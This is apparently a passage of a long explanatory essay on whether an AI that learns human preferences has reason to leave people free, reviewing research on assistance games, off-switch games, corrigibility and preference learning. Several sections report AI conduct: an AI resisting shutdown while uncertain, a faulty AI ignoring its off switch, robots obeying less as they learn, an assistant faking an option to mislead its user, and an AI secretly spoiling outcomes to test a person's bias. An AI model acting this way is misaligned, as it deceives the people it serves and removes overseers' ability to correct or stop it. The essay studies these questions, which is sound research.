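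Chen and Risen then asked 80 people to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose after the first ranking, and in the second ranking their chosen print gained an average of 2.20 places on the rejected one. The other half chose after both rankings, so their choice couldn't have affected either ranking, yet the print they chose had still gained 1.75 places.

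The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. In a second study, 100 people knew that they would receive the print they chose. The gains were 1.94 places for those who chose after the first ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after the second, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Choosing may therefore have had some effect, but roughly half to four-fifths of the apparent change also occurred in people who hadn't yet chosen.

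Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the classic experiment will always show this change on average, even if preferences are fixed. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), found that the proof is wrong. Under the same assumptions, fixed preferences can produce an apparent change in either direction, or none. The original claim holds when the two items start with identical ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi still agreed that the experiment is flawed, because it can show a change where there is none.

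Better evidence comes from experiments in which the choice reveals nothing about the person. Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe a 2010 study by Tali Sharot and colleagues, who fixed the choices in advance but led participants to believe they had made them themselves. The participants still came to rate the "chosen" options higher. Choosing something, or believing you chose it, therefore probably does change preferences, though the classic experiments can't show by how much. If an AI steers Ana towards soup and she thinks she chose it freely, she may come to like soup more, and her later choices would then seem to confirm that the AI was right.

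### Tastes shaped by an earlier menu

A lack of options can also change what people want. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting what they can't have. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. They argued that people who live with severe deprivation may learn to expect little and so appear content. Mill had described something similar in people who follow custom so closely that they no longer have any other inclinations.

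Suppose Ana's canteen served no fish for twenty years and now serves it every day, but she never takes it. Her choice is free in the evidential sense, but it has several possible explanations. She may have tried fish elsewhere and disliked it. She may never have tasted it, and would like it if she did. Or she may have stopped wanting it so long ago that even tasting it wouldn't change her mind.

If she doesn't know what fish is like, a few lunches could show whether she likes it. But if she has stopped wanting it, watching her for longer would only make the AI more confident that she doesn't want it. Her choices would be consistent, so they would pass the tests economists use to detect irrational shoppers. Unlike the smoker, she wouldn't regret them either. An AI that saw only her lunches couldn't tell that the old menu had shaped her tastes.

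Sen and Nussbaum responded by asking what people are able to do and be, as well as what they say they want. An AI could do this too, but it would need a view about what is good for people that doesn't come from their choices. It might also dismiss any choice it disagreed with as adaptive. People sometimes give up a wish for good reasons, and Elster distinguished people who deliberately reshape their desires from those whose desires shrink without their noticing. An AI couldn't tell from Ana's lunches which of these had happened.

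Adaptation also means that removing options can damage the evidence even after the AI restores them. If an AI takes fish off Ana's menu for a week, it can record the change and still interpret her choices correctly. But after twenty years without fish, even a perfect record of the menus won't show what she would have wanted if fish had always been available.

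## Does this give the AI a reason to leave people free, and for how long?

Losing evidence gives an AI a reason to leave people free only if the evidence would have helped it serve them better. The value of information measures how much better one expects to decide after seeing a piece of evidence than before.

Suppose an AI must order Ana's meal for a flight. It thinks there is a 70% chance that she prefers pasta to fish, and the right meal is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing. If it orders pasta now, the expected value to her is 7. If it lets her choose, and she knows what she likes, the expected value is 10, so letting her choose adds 3. If the AI were 99% sure, letting her choose would add only 0.1. And if the airline served only pasta, learning her opinion of fish would add nothing to this decision, however much information it contained.

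### One goal that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the assistance game. The person and the robot receive the same reward, and the robot starts with only a probability for each set of preferences the person might have. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the person to teach it, because both do better once the robot knows what she wants.

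In their example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes many more. Suppose a paperclip is worth 48p to her and a staple 52p. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth £1.04. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth £46.80. If she instead makes one of each, worth 4p less than two staples, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth £50. She therefore does better by choosing something she likes slightly less, because her choice also signals to the robot what to make.

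In this example the person takes her turn, and then the robot acts alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call these stages the learning phase and the deployment phase. The model gives the robot a reason to pay attention to her choice, but no reason to offer her another one.

### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while she decides whether to stop it. If she always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her. A robot that treated being switched off as a random event would never gain by waiting.

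The same reasoning applies to any decision that an AI could take out of someone's hands. Suppose a plan is worth +10 to Ana with probability p and −10 otherwise, and she misjudges it with probability e. The AI's expected results are:

acting at once: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

letting her decide: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Letting her decide is better than acting at once only while the AI's confidence, p, is below 1 − e, where e is her error rate. If she is wrong 5% of the time, the AI does better to act at once when it is more than 95% sure.

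| Chance that the plan is good for her | Acting at once | Letting her decide | Gain from letting her decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 | +3.5 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | −0.4 |

The threshold is the point at which her refusal can no longer change the AI's decision. If the AI starts at 60%, a refusal lowers its probability to 7%, so it should drop the plan. If it starts at 99%, a refusal lowers it only to 84%. An AI that could overrule her would go ahead anyway, so her answer has no value to it.

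The AI can cross the threshold quickly. If it starts at 60% and Ana approves the plan, its probability rises to 97%. If the same plan comes up again and her preferences haven't changed, the AI already does better that time by not asking.

The AI's reason to leave people free lasts longer when a mistake would be more serious. Suppose Ana would lose 1,000 instead of 10 from a bad plan. Letting her decide is then better than acting at once until the AI is about 99.95% sure the plan is good. But if the AI is less than 84% sure, it does better to drop the plan without asking, because she might approve a bad plan by mistake.

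Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general formula for a robot whose uncertainty about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled

Responsiveness is how much the person's chance of approving the plan rises, on average, as the plan gets better for her. The robot gains less from letting her decide when it is more certain whether the plan is good for her, or when she is less reliable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

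Designers could try to preserve the gain by making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a person who tells the robot what she prefers. If she is only partly rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain about her preferences.

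### Helping someone who is still learning

In these games the person knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still finding out what she wants. In each round, she suggests one of several options, and the robot sees her suggestion but may pick a different one. She then finds out how good the robot's pick was, but the robot sees only her next suggestion.

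The robot can't learn which option is best for her unless her suggestions reveal enough. Chan and colleagues proved that if the robot picks a wrong option with probability at most f, her suggestions must have provided at least this much information about which option is best:

(1 − f) × log₂(number of options) − 1 bits

With a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits for four options and 2.6 bits for 16. Her own experience must contain at least that much information, so an AI that stopped her from trying things would also limit what it could learn from her.

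In the experiments, simulated people chose among four options for 50 rounds. Each option had a fixed chance, unknown to the person, of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0. Chan and colleagues tested five ways of learning and trained a robot to help each one. The robots helped the four imperfect learners but slightly hurt the fifth, which was already close to ideal.

The best learners weren't always the easiest to help. One strategy repeats an option if it has just given a reward and otherwise switches at random. It does badly alone because it never settles on the best option, but the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last option gave a reward. With help, the strategy's regret, the total it lost by not always having the best option, fell to 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best strategy without help.

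Across 12 strategies, the more a person's first five suggestions revealed about the best option, the lower the regret when the robot helped (r = −0.82). This supports the idea that informative choices are useful to an AI, but all the people were simulated. The correlation also doesn't show that the choices had to be free, because the robot needed only to learn what the person would have chosen and could overrule every suggestion.

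When the robot assumed that people already knew what they wanted, four of the five kinds of learner did worse than with no help. For example, someone who usually picked whatever had given the best results so far gained 2.1 points with a robot that accounted for this, but lost 4.0 points with one that treated her early picks as settled preferences.

Chan and colleagues also showed that such a robot can get stuck in a feedback loop. If Ana's first soup is good and she asks for it again, the AI may keep ordering soup, so she never finds out that she would prefer the salad.

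In another version of the game, the robot either picks an option itself or lets the person pick, so it can observe her choices only by letting them take effect. The trained robot typically began by trying the options for her, so that she could learn what they were like, then watched her choose, and finally chose for her until the end. It had a reason to leave her free only in the middle stage. In a longer game with fixed preferences, this stage would probably take up a smaller share of the rounds, because the robot could use what it had learned for longer.

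An AI that takes over may also correct things that aren't mistakes. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulated a cautious person and a robot that corrected for her caution. The robot's help raised her average return from 82.0 to 84.1 when the risky option was better, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It lowered her return from 161.4 to 159.2 when the safe option was better, which was significant. Both effects are small, and the robot knew exactly how cautious she was. A real AI would also have to decide whether a person's caution was a bias or what the person wanted.

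### When the AI has learned enough

Critics of assistance games argue that a capable AI would soon stop needing to defer to people. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is closely associated with this objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out in detail.

Suppose an AI manages Ana's savings. It thinks she wants to retire early, buy a house or leave money to her nieces, and considers each equally likely. It starts saving for early retirement, but she reaches for the off switch. It infers that early retirement isn't her goal and that the other two are still equally likely. If it splits the money between them, it expects to achieve 50% of what is possible. If she switches it off and manages the money herself, she will achieve 60%. If these were its only two options, the AI would let her switch it off.

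But it could also stay on, keep watching her until it knows which goal is right, and then achieve 90%. By its own calculation, that is the best option. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain. Its need for evidence gives it a reason to observe her, but not necessarily to let her stop it.

Doubts that evidence can settle eventually go away, and the AI's reason to listen goes away with them. Designers can't fix this by giving the AI doubts that no evidence could settle, because then it would have no reason to listen in the first place. Like Russell's travel agent, it would just choose the best compromise.

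Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, observed the decline in simulations of a robot that inferred what a person wanted from her imperfect orders. The robot served her better than one that always obeyed. It obeyed less as it learned more, and eventually followed her orders only when they were the best options available.

An AI may bypass someone even when it is uncertain and she makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person asks an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or new system, and only the AI knows which system its code is for. Code for the old system is worth 3 if it matches and −1 if it doesn't. Code for the new system is worth 5 if it matches and −5 if it doesn't, because the mismatch crashes the computer.

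If the AI always asks for permission but can't say which code it has, the average result is 1. If it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average is 1.75. If it could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly every time, and the average would be 2. So the AI has a reason to keep her informed as well as to leave her free to decide. But Garber and colleagues found that letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less. They also proved that an AI that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

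If the AI has learned Ana's preferences correctly, she may lose little when it stops needing her choices as evidence. She may prefer to make her own decisions, and an AI that aims to satisfy her preferences should respect that too. This reason to leave her free doesn't depend on the AI needing evidence, so it can last after the AI has learned everything about her.

The greater danger is an AI that is certain and wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It isn't quite sure what that colour is, so it has some reason to ask people, but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

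Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how a programming error could have this effect. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which makes the AI value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty AI is still uncertain about the person's preferences, but it rates the risky action higher either way, so no instruction can change its decision. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the AI can add to it in all the other cases combined.

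An off switch doesn't help if the AI can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty AI ignores it. If the programmers build the AI so it must obey, the person can get an average of 0.9. But the losses return if the AI can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

### Changing tastes, new options and self-doubt

Defenders of the evidential reason can reply that people's preferences change, so the AI never finishes learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which a person may have a different preference in every round. She sees her preference and acts on it, and the AI responds to her action without seeing the preference. Even if the AI learns what her actions mean, it still needs to see her action in each round to know what she wants.

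The person and the AI can learn together efficiently, so that their average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would achieve. This guarantee applies only if the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what happens in the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that there are fundamental limits when it does, so an AI that shapes Ana's tastes can't rely on the guarantee.

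How often the AI has a reason to check someone's preferences depends on how quickly they change. Suppose it is 99% sure that Ana likes a plan, she misjudges plans 5% of the time, and there is a 2% chance each month that her preference reverses. After three months without checking, the AI's confidence falls below her 95% accuracy, so it should let her decide again. If the monthly chance is 0.1%, it can wait more than three and a half years. Changing preferences therefore give the AI a recurring reason to let people choose, but when someone's tastes are stable, that reason may justify only an occasional check.

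New options can also renew the AI's reason to leave people free. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an AI that can ask a human mentor what to do. The AI must avoid irreparable harm in every round, so even a low error rate isn't enough. An AI that is 99.9% safe each day has only a 37% chance of avoiding such harm for 1,000 days.

Plaut and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, an AI that doesn't keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and what was safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the AI can ask less and less often and still do almost as well as the mentor. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the AI likewise acts alone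 in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

A new option therefore gives the AI a reason to leave Ana free only if it is unlike anything the AI has seen her choose. If the canteen adds another vegetable soup, the AI may be able to predict what she will think of it. If she has to decide whether to move abroad for the first time, having watched her choose a thousand lunches won't help the AI much. This favours leaving her free to make big, unusual decisions, which are often the ones that matter most to her. But the AI may learn something from other people's decisions about moving, and if it controls which options she gets, it can keep them familiar.

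The AI might also doubt its model of her. Suppose the model gives a plan a 99% chance of being good, but the AI thinks the model might be worthless, in which case the chance would be 50%. The AI's overall confidence would fall below 95% only if it put the probability that the model is worthless at more than about 8%. That much doubt may be reasonable at first, but it is hard to justify after the model has correctly predicted thousands of her choices.

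Milli and colleagues tested a way for a robot to detect a bad model of a person's preferences. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the robot concludes that the model is missing something the person cares about and keeps obeying. In simulations, a robot with this check did better than one without it when the model was incomplete, and just as well when it wasn't. They also found that robots obeyed too little if their models left out something that mattered, and more than necessary if their models included things that didn't.

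Carey showed that such a check can fail. Suppose an AI can't distinguish a good action from a harmful one. It sees the person choose the good action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, takes over, and performs the harmful action indefinitely. An AI can doubt its model only in ways that the model or the check allows for.

Carey prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, so that it still works even if the rest of the system is flawed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving an AI several goals in strict order of priority, with safety above the task. Either design could make an AI accept correction after it has stopped learning from people, but the AI would be following a built-in rule rather than seeking evidence.

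### Would a thousand free people be enough?

Even while the AI needs evidence, it may not need everyone's. To estimate the share of a population that prefers soup to salad, to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs a random sample of about

1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.03² = 1,067 people

The number of people an AI would need to observe is almost the same for a large town as for the whole world. It could leave about 1,070 people free to choose, watch them, and decide for everyone else. Because it learns nothing from choices it doesn't see, it would have no evidential reason to leave anyone free where it wasn't watching, and it would have a reason to watch people more closely.

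But an AI can know what a population prefers without knowing what Ana prefers. Suppose it learns that a plan is good for exactly 60% of people and knows nothing else about her. The chance that the plan is good for her is still 60%, so the AI expects 5.5 if it lets her decide and 2 if it acts at once. The gain comes from letting her use her own knowledge, so the AI doesn't have to see what she chooses. The sampling objection is therefore a strong argument against leaving people free just to collect data, but a weaker one if the aim is to get each person's decision right.

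The AI can narrow this gap by learning how preferences vary with people's traits. If ten yes-or-no traits matter, and each combination matters separately, there are 1,024 kinds of people. Sampling 1,070 people of each kind would take about 1.1 million people. With 23 such traits, it would take about 9 billion, more than the number of people alive. If each trait instead affects preferences independently of the others, the AI needs far fewer people, because each person sampled provides evidence about every trait. It would also need evidence from different situations, since someone who wants a quick lunch at work may want a long one on holiday.

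In the assistive bandit experiments, Chan and colleagues trained robots to help different kinds of people, then tested each robot on the other kinds, with mixed results. A robot trained to help someone who usually picks the option that has worked best so far also helped all the other imperfect learners. A robot trained on the near-ideal learner made five of the six kinds of people worse off, including people who already knew what they wanted.

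A sample also tends to miss unusual people. If one person in 1,000 has a certain preference, a sample of 1,070 people has about a one-in-three chance of including nobody who has it. The same sample would almost certainly miss Hayek's one person in a million.

The evidential reason can fail to protect a minority even when the AI knows the minority exists. Suppose a plan is good for 99% of a million people, and the AI can't tell who the other 1% are. If it imposes the plan on everyone, it harms 10,000 people. If it lets everyone decide and 5% misjudge, 49,500 people wrongly refuse the plan and 500 wrongly accept it. An AI that only adds up the gains and losses would impose the plan. But someone who misses out through her own mistake may have a weaker complaint than someone who has a harmful plan forced on her.

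### AIs with other aims

Evidence about people's preferences has this kind of value only to an AI that aims to satisfy those preferences. If an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, learning that Ana likes soup won't help it decide what to make. It might study people to predict them, bargain with them or sell to them. But it would need information about how they behave under the conditions it plans to create, and getting that might not require free choices. For example, a recommender that maximises viewing time has to predict what will keep Ana watching, whether or not she would rather be asleep.

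An AI with other aims may have other reasons to leave people some freedom. For example, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AIs that depend on people to restore them after failures. If people prefer to restore AIs that behave well towards them, good behaviour improves an AI's chances of being restored. Like the need for evidence, this reason weakens as AIs become more capable, because they may learn to restore themselves.

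Designers could also include people's power to pursue their goals in the AI's objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an AI that tries to increase this power and share it fairly. Such an AI would value Ana's options even if it knew exactly which one she would take. But it might also manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause or destroy it.

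## Could experiments, questions or simulated people replace free choices?

Even an AI that still has a lot to learn about people's preferences might learn faster by arranging their choices than by letting them choose freely. The canteen that offered Ana a different pair of dishes on each of three days learned her whole ranking, while the one that offered the full menu all year might learn only her favourite. If this is true in general, an AI's need for evidence is a reason for it to control people's choices rather than leave them free.

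### How fast a controller could learn

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated uncertainty about a person's rewards that experiments can remove from uncertainty they can't. Experiments can't distinguish rewards of 1, 2 and 3 from rewards of 10, 20 and 30, because both lead to the same behaviour everywhere, but this difference is only one of units and doesn't matter. Experiments also can't rule out that the person is indifferent to everything.

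Other uncertainty arises because the learner has seen too few environments. The woman who walks home through the park, for example, may do so only to post her letters. A learner can remove this kind of uncertainty by changing the environment, such as by moving the postbox.

Amin and Singh proved that a learner that can set up any environment needs very few experiments. Suppose an AI is learning how much Ana values each of 16 dishes. It pairs them off and lets her choose one from each pair, then pairs off the winners, and after four rounds it has found her favourite. Four more rounds, keeping the losers, find her least favourite. For each of the other 14 dishes, the AI then offers her a choice between that dish and a gamble that gives her either her favourite or her least favourite. The gamble starts with a 50% chance of her favourite. If she turns it down, the AI raises the chance to 75%,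 and if she accepts, it lowers the chance to 25%. Each choice halves the range in which the dish's value could lie. After seven choices, that range is less than 1% of the gap between her favourite and least favourite.

That makes 15 experiments, and 1,024 dishes would need only 27. In general, the number of experiments grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of outcomes and ε is the error allowed.

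But each experiment can contain many choices, because the learner sees what the person would do in every situation in that environment. The 15 experiments with 16 dishes contain 128 choices in total, and the 27 experiments with 1,024 dishes contain 9,200. At one choice per lunch, Ana would need about four months for the first set and 25 years for the second.

The result also assumes that her rewards never change and that she always chooses what is best for her. If she dislikes risk, she will turn down gambles that are worth more to her on average, and the AI will overrate the dishes she takes instead. Mistakes are also a problem because the search moves each gamble towards the point where she finds it hard to choose. If a dish is worth half a unit more to her than the gamble, she picks it only 62% of the time under the noisy-choice model with β at 1. The AI would have to repeat the choice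 about 40 times to be 95% sure that most of her picks were correct.

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for a learner to have this much control. They also studied a learner that has to pick from a fixed list of environments, and showed that it does nearly as well as the best possible plan if it always picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards. They tested this rule on simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Methods that saw only one maze did badly, and even the best of them misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

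In all these experiments the learner places the walls, but the agent chooses its own path. If the learner also chose the path, the path would not be evidence of the agent's preferences.

### Faking a choice

An AI that can't change the real options might lie about them. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied assistance games in which the person and the AI may each see only part of the situation. They found that an AI that fully shares a person's goals can still have a reason to mislead that person.

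In their example, a person picks one of two computers to run a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is designed for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about whether AMD or Intel made its ordinary processor. Both of today's computers are ordinary, so her pick will show only which brand she likes. But the assistant will later have to choose between a graphics computer and an ordinary one for her, so it makes one of today's computers look like a graphics computer and watches which one she picks.

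Suppose the right kind of computer will be worth 10 to her later, and her preferred brand is worth 1 today. If the assistant shows her the truth, she gets her brand, and the assistant later has a 50% chance of choosing the right kind, for an expected total of 1 + 5 = 6. If the assistant lies, she has only a 50% chance of getting her brand, but the assistant later chooses the right kind, for an expected total of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

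If the assistant could ask her, the total would be 11, minus the trouble of answering. The lie is better only if that trouble exceeds 0.5. Emmons and colleagues reply that an assistant may have many decisions to make, and asking about each one would be cumbersome. That is a good reason not to ask every time, but she only has to answer once if her preference is stable.

They proved that the assistant has no need to mislead her if the two can exchange messages freely or if she plays the game optimally. To play optimally, she could, for example, pick the first computer to signal that she prefers graphics computers and the second to signal that she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues think this is implausible, because she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand, and she would have to ignore which brand she wanted.

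An assistant may also withhold information to help someone who makes mistakes. In another of their examples, a person chooses between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth nothing, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual shows which is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. Under the noisy-choice model with β at 1, she averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she makes more mistakes when she knows the difference is small. Neither she nor the assistant has private information, so the incentive to withhold information doesn't come from a need to communicate.

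### Spoiling the soup

An AI might also want to experiment because people can misjudge their own experiences. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled someone who repeatedly chooses among options and learns how often each one turns out well. The AI sees her choices, but not how they turn out or how the outcomes seem to her.

Suppose Ana recognises 75% of good meals as good and mistakes 15% of bad meals for good ones. If four dishes are really good 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time, they will seem good to her 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that her orders will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person in a canteen where the second set of figures are the true rates. An AI that sees only orders can only guess which of the two people it is watching, however long it watches.

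This bias wouldn't stop the AI from finding her best dish, because she would still rank the dishes correctly. But if she recognised only 30% of good meals and mistook 80% of bad meals for good ones, her ranking would be reversed, and she would come to prefer the worst dish.

Someone with confirmation bias is more likely to mistake a bad result for a good one if she already thinks well of the option. Biechy and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about her starting beliefs, she may stick with a worse option forever. In a simulation with four options, the biased person lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one over 1,000 rounds.

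An AI can expose this bias by making the option fail every time. An unbiased person soon gives up on it, while a biased person who is already confident in it keeps choosing it. In one version of the test, the AI also forces the person to choose that option. In another, it lets her choose freely and spoils the result whenever she chooses that option.

In simulations, an AI needed 16 rounds with forced choices to tell the two types apart with 95% accuracy, assuming both were equally common, and 27 rounds without forced choices. The version without forced choices was easier on unbiased people, who experienced an average of 9.6 failures instead of 16.1 because they could switch to something else.

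If the canteen used the gentler version on Ana, it would secretly ruin her soup every time she ordered it. She could still order anything on the menu, but that freedom would not protect her from the experiment.

The theorems cover the two kinds of bias differently:

| | Same distortion whatever she believes | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watching her choices | Can't reveal the bias | Nobody has proved whether this can reveal it |
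| Making an option fail | Can't reveal the bias if she always recognises failures; otherwise may help, but the theorem doesn't say how much | Reveals the bias if she is already confident in the option |

Biechy and colleagues ran no experiments on people. They acknowledge that 16 failures in a row could make real users give up on a system, and that detecting a bias doesn't correct it. A person who keeps choosing an option after several failures may also be right about it. They say AI systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that any tests on people should require consent and involve low stakes.

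### Asking people

Asking people what they want doesn't require tricking them, but what they say may not match what they choose. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the two using PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. The 1,396 participants first said how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then talked to chatbots and scored up to four answers to the same opening message on a 100-point scale.

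Length, which the survey hadn't covered, was the feature most strongly associated with high scores. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average.

When the researchers measured each quality from the text, for example by using variety of vocabulary as a sign of creativity, they found no reliable match on average between people's priorities and their scores. But people who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to chatbots that other participants had rated highly for it. Their priorities were therefore evidence of their preferences, but didn't show which features of an answer they would reward.

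More specific comments were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. The automatic method for detecting these requests missed most of them, so the size of this relationship is uncertain. Still, an AI would probably learn more by asking Ana whether she wants a smaller portion than by asking how much she values healthy eating.

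Neither what people said about their preferences nor how they scored answers in other conversations helped much with predicting their individual choices. A model that treated everyone alike correctly predicted which of two answers a person would score higher 65.8% of the time. Adding people's stated priorities gave no detectable improvement, and adding their specific comments raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. Learning from each person's scores in other conversations didn't reliably help either. A better model of people in general, with no personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points. Participants differed in stable ways, but half of them had six or fewer conversations, too few to measure those differences well.

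When someone's words and choices disagree, the words may be the better evidence. Longer answers seemed more factual to participants, so someone who said she wanted facts may have scored longer ones higher for that reason. An AI that learned from her scores would then give her long answers, when it could have listened to her and tried to give her accurate ones.

Answers to questions must also be free in the evidential sense. If the AI asks leading questions or makes one answer easier to give, it steers the person just as a default option would.

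### Simulating people

An AI could bother people even less by questioning simulations of them. Researchers have built "digital twins", which are language models given information about a particular person and told to answer as that person would.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a job or share an article. The researchers gave each twin its human's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, which had taken about two and a half hours to collect. They also tested models with less information. In the table, 100% accuracy would mean that every answer matched the person's exactly, and the correlation shows how well the model captured differences between people.

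| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers from the person | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Age, income and other demographic details | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The 500 answers made the twins better at telling people apart, but barely more accurate. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Newer language models didn't do better overall. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality tests, where a model can have a low average error just by giving answers close to most people's.

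Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, got better results with 1,052 American adults. Each person gave a two-hour interview to an AI and filled in surveys. In the revised version of the study, simulations that used Claude Opus 5.5 and both the interviews and surveys correctly predicted 72.8% of people's answers to a social survey. Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and people gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. The simulations therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between those two figures.

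The simulations did much worse at predicting what people would do in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with someone else or entrust to them. Their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The interviews and surveys didn't improve these predictions. A simulation may therefore predict how much Ana would give to charity poorly, even if it predicts what she would say about charity well.

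Simulations may also be bad at showing how an AI's steering affects people. Peng and colleagues' twins showed no default effect in a new experiment but a strong one in a classic experiment. The researchers think the language model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment. An AI that used twins to estimate how often people accept its defaults could get a number that reflects published research rather than its users' behavior.

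A simulation can still reduce the number of real choices an AI needs to see. Park and colleagues found that removing 80% of each interview lowered the accuracy of interview-based simulations only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a short conversation with Ana might be almost as useful as a long one. But people still have to supply the original information and update it when their preferences change. The researchers also needed real people's answers to find the simulations' errors.

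### People who know they are being tested

An AI can't assume that people will choose normally if they know it is learning from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with 750 people and a music player. They told some participants that the player's algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned mainly from how long they listened to each song. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much. Nearly half of the participants said they also adapted their behaviour on real platforms. Some of them ignored things they liked so they wouldn't see too much of the same.

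People may even give up money to teach an AI something. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People who thought their decisions would train an AI were more willing to lose money by refusing unfair offers. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that they kept doing this when it no longer served any purpose. The researchers didn't ask them why. Participants may have wanted the AI to be fair, or the experiment may have brought out an existing dislike of unfair offers. The payouts were also small, at $1 to $6 according to WashU.

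People can also choose differently when they are told that an AI is predicting their choice. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants could give up a guaranteed dollar and take only what was in another box. They were more likely to give up the dollar if they thought an AI had filled the box based on a prediction of their choice than if they thought a random wheel had determined its contents. Predictions from human experts had a slightly larger effect than predictions from AI, so the effect isn't unique to AI.

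Choices changed in these ways can still be useful evidence. In the paperclip example, the person chose something she liked slightly less in order to teach the robot, and the robot learned more because it took this into account. But the AI has to account correctly for what the person believes about it. If Ana skips a song because she doesn't want ten more like it, and the AI assumes she chose without considering the future, it will conclude that she dislikes the song.

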